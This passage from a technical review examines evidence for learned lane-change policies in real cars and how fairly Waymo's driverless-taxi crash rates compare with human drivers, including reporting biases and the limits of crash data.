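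Tests with model cars also leave out much of what makes mixed traffic difficult. The cars drive slowly, and their tyres, weight and motor delays do not scale down in proportion. There is also no human driver in the car behind to decide whether to let the ego vehicle in. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines physical robots, V2V messages and the CARLA simulator, and calls the interaction between human-driven and connected automated vehicles a major open challenge.

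### Learned policies on full-size cars

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Lane Change Decision Algorithm Based on Deep Q Network for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a DQN in a real car on a highway. They trained it in PreScan, a commercial simulator, with random variation in the traffic. The network used processed data from the car's perception system to decide when to change lanes and which lane to enter. Before the road test, the team compared it with a rule-based model on a test bench. They concluded that the DQN improved efficiency, ensured safety and made decisions closer to a human driver's.

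The test shows that a DQN could run in a car and choose lanes in real traffic four years ago. The abstract of that work does not name the rule or state the number of interventions or the distance driven, and the word "safety" means little without the distance.

Yavas, Kumbasar and Ure (2023), in *A Real-World Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe and Human-Like Tactical Decision-Making*, studied how to transfer a policy from simulation to a real car. They set up two simulators with data from real driving. They trained the policy on large amounts of varied experience from the simpler simulator and regularly tested it during training in the more realistic one, so that it would not learn the first simulator's quirks. They then used the policy on a real car without further tuning. Zhang and colleagues had published their highway test the year before, although Yavas and colleagues believed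 theirs was the first deep reinforcement learning policy to change lanes in the real world.

A car can also learn on the road if a person takes over before its mistakes cause a crash. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a real vehicle began with an untrained policy and drove almost at random, so its supervisor often had to take over. Takeovers rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps the car could finish its route alone, and on a different route it steered around a stationary vehicle. A supervisor would have much less time to take over if the car were learning to enter a gap on a motorway.

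A policy that improves in simulation can also improve in a real car, even if it still drives poorly. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) compared two versions of a driving policy on a full-size vehicle. One had learned by imitating human drivers, and the other was trained further with reinforcement learning, which raised its simulator score from 0.861 to 0.904. In all six paired drives, the second version got further before a person had to intervene. If the two versions were equally good, the second would go further in all six drives 1.6% of the time.

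But on a 144 m route, the first version drove an average of 41.2 m before an intervention, and the second drove 51.6 m. Neither had trained on data from this vehicle. The simulator results had ranked the two policies correctly, but a score of 0.904 did not mean that the car could drive the route. The task did not involve changing lanes.

At least one driver-assistance product, openpilot, has steered users' cars with a learned policy. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) compares three ways of training such a policy. The version trained only on recorded driving matched the recorded paths best, with an average error of 0.361, but completed 8 of 20 simulated lane-change tests. The two versions trained by driving in a simulator, both later deployed in openpilot, had errors of 0.369 and 0.394 and completed 20 and 19 of the tests.

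This supports the earlier warning about learning from recordings. A policy that copies each recorded moment well may still be unable to recover from its own small errors, because the recordings contain few such errors. The openpilot policies output steering directly, so their success does not show whether a Q-network can rank gaps correctly.

### Sideways and rear-end crashes of driverless taxis

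The largest set of road data comes from Waymo, which runs a taxi service in several American cities. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crash type | Injury crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, human drivers | Airbag crashes, Waymo | Airbag crashes, human drivers |
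|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral | 12 | 68 | 3 | 23 |
| Front-to-rear | 88 | 169 | 34 | 57 |
| Intersection | 15 | 404 | 12 | 241 |

Lateral crashes are the crash type closest to lane changing, although they also include crashes that don't involve a lane change. Waymo's taxis had one lateral crash with an injury every 36 million km, compared with one every 6.4 million km for human drivers. The difference is too large to be due to chance.

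The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, which made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those in the human comparison. An automated car has less control over these crashes when it is in front.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined who hit whom in crashes involving automated vehicles, using reports that American operators must file with the federal government. Jang assembled 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026 and compared those up to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The study covers every operator, but 79% of the driverless incidents in the comparison were Waymo's.

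In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit the automated car about eight times as often as it hit them. For human drivers the ratio is one to one, because each two-car crash has one striking car and one struck car. In same-direction sideswipes, the automated car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. A stationary car is not changing lanes, so the other vehicle's movement probably caused most of these contacts.

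The automated car may still be partly responsible for crashes counted in either figure. If it moves into a tight gap and the vehicle behind hits its rear bumper, Jang's main ratio counts it as the vehicle struck, as in any other rear-end crash, because the ratio depends on which parts of the vehicles touched. A policy that cut in dangerously could therefore do well on this measure.

Sudden braking could have a similar effect. Jang acknowledges that a car that often brakes abruptly would be hit more often, which would make it look less likely to hit others. Jang sees no sign of this bias because the automated cars were not stationary unusually often when hit from behind. This is weak evidence, since a car that brakes too sharply may be hit while it is still moving.

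The sideswipe figure also does not show why the car had stopped. It may have been waiting at a red light, as in ordinary driving. It may instead have stopped in an awkward place because its software could not choose an action, and that excessive caution would have put the car at risk.

### How fair the comparisons are

Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, while operators of automated cars must report even light contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing all reported crashes would make automated cars look worse than they are, so Waymo focuses on injuries and airbag deployments.

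Waymo also raises the human injury figures because a federal estimate suggests that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The lateral result depends less on this correction than the front-to-rear result does. If Waymo divided the police figures by 0.68, the uncorrected comparison would be 12 lateral crashes for Waymo against 46 for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear crashes against 115. The lateral reduction would fall from 82% to 74%, and the front-to-rear reduction from 48% to 23%. Leaving out the correction would be unfair to Waymo, so the true figures are probably closer to the published ones.

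Empty taxis bias the injury comparison in Waymo's favour. About half of the driverless cars in Jang's data had no passengers when they crashed, so nobody inside could be hurt. In the crashes Jang used to compare severity, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty automated car, 44% with an occupied one and 66% with human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo also had far fewer lateral crashes in which airbags deployed, a measure that depends less on the number of passengers.

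Counting tows can also distort the results, because an operator may tow an automated car with only slight damage if a sensor has lost its calibration. When Jang counted any towed vehicle as a sign of a serious crash, same-direction sideswipes made up 2.2 times as large a share of automated crashes as of human ones. The ratio fell to 0.34 when only a tow of the other vehicle counted. The choice of definition could therefore determine whether automated cars appear to have a problem with sideswipes.

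The text of the reports has its own bias because the operators write it. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes and checked its results against data on which parts of the vehicles had touched. These data showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way, so Jang based the rear-end ratio on the contact data.

Waymo (2025) notes in its data documentation that the federal reporting rules changed after 16 June 2025. A change in the number of reports after that date may therefore come from the new rules rather than from a change in driving.

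Other comparisons also favour Waymo. Jang cites a July 2026 analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, which found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than the general driving population. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of the newest cars, which often brake automatically or warn of a collision. The taxis' better equipment therefore explains little of the difference between Waymo and the average driver.

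### From fleet records to lane-change decisions

Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways. A taxi changing lanes at 40 km/h and a car merging into traffic at 110 km/h face different closing speeds, so the low lateral crash rate does not necessarily apply to the freeway lane changes that most DQN studies simulate.

The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle, because police data do not count such a vehicle as part of the crash. If an automated car cuts in and the driver behind swerves into a third vehicle, the automated car may not appear in the figures. The human figures omit such cases too, but the omission matters here because a selfish lane-changing policy would cause this kind of harm.

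Crash totals do not show which part of a system made or prevented a mistake. A Q-network, a set of rules or a planner that compares predicted paths could have chosen the lane, and a separate safety check could have blocked many bad choices before the one that led to a crash. Waymo's low crash rate is therefore evidence about its whole system and does not support deep Q-learning or V2V in particular.

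Crash files are even less useful for measuring excessive caution, because they leave out the safe gaps a car didn't take, the exits it missed and the queue that formed behind it. Two fleets could have the same crash rate even if one regularly delayed other traffic.

Records of individual decisions would be more informative. For each possible lane change, an operator could record the gaps, the age of any messages, the action the policy selected, whether the check blocked it, and how hard the follower then braked. At one lane change every 5 km, a test car would make 1,000 in 5,000 km. If 20 of them forced the follower to brake harder than 4 m/s², the rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. That is precise enough to distinguish a policy that rarely forces hard braking from one that often does, with far less driving than a comparison of crash counts would need.
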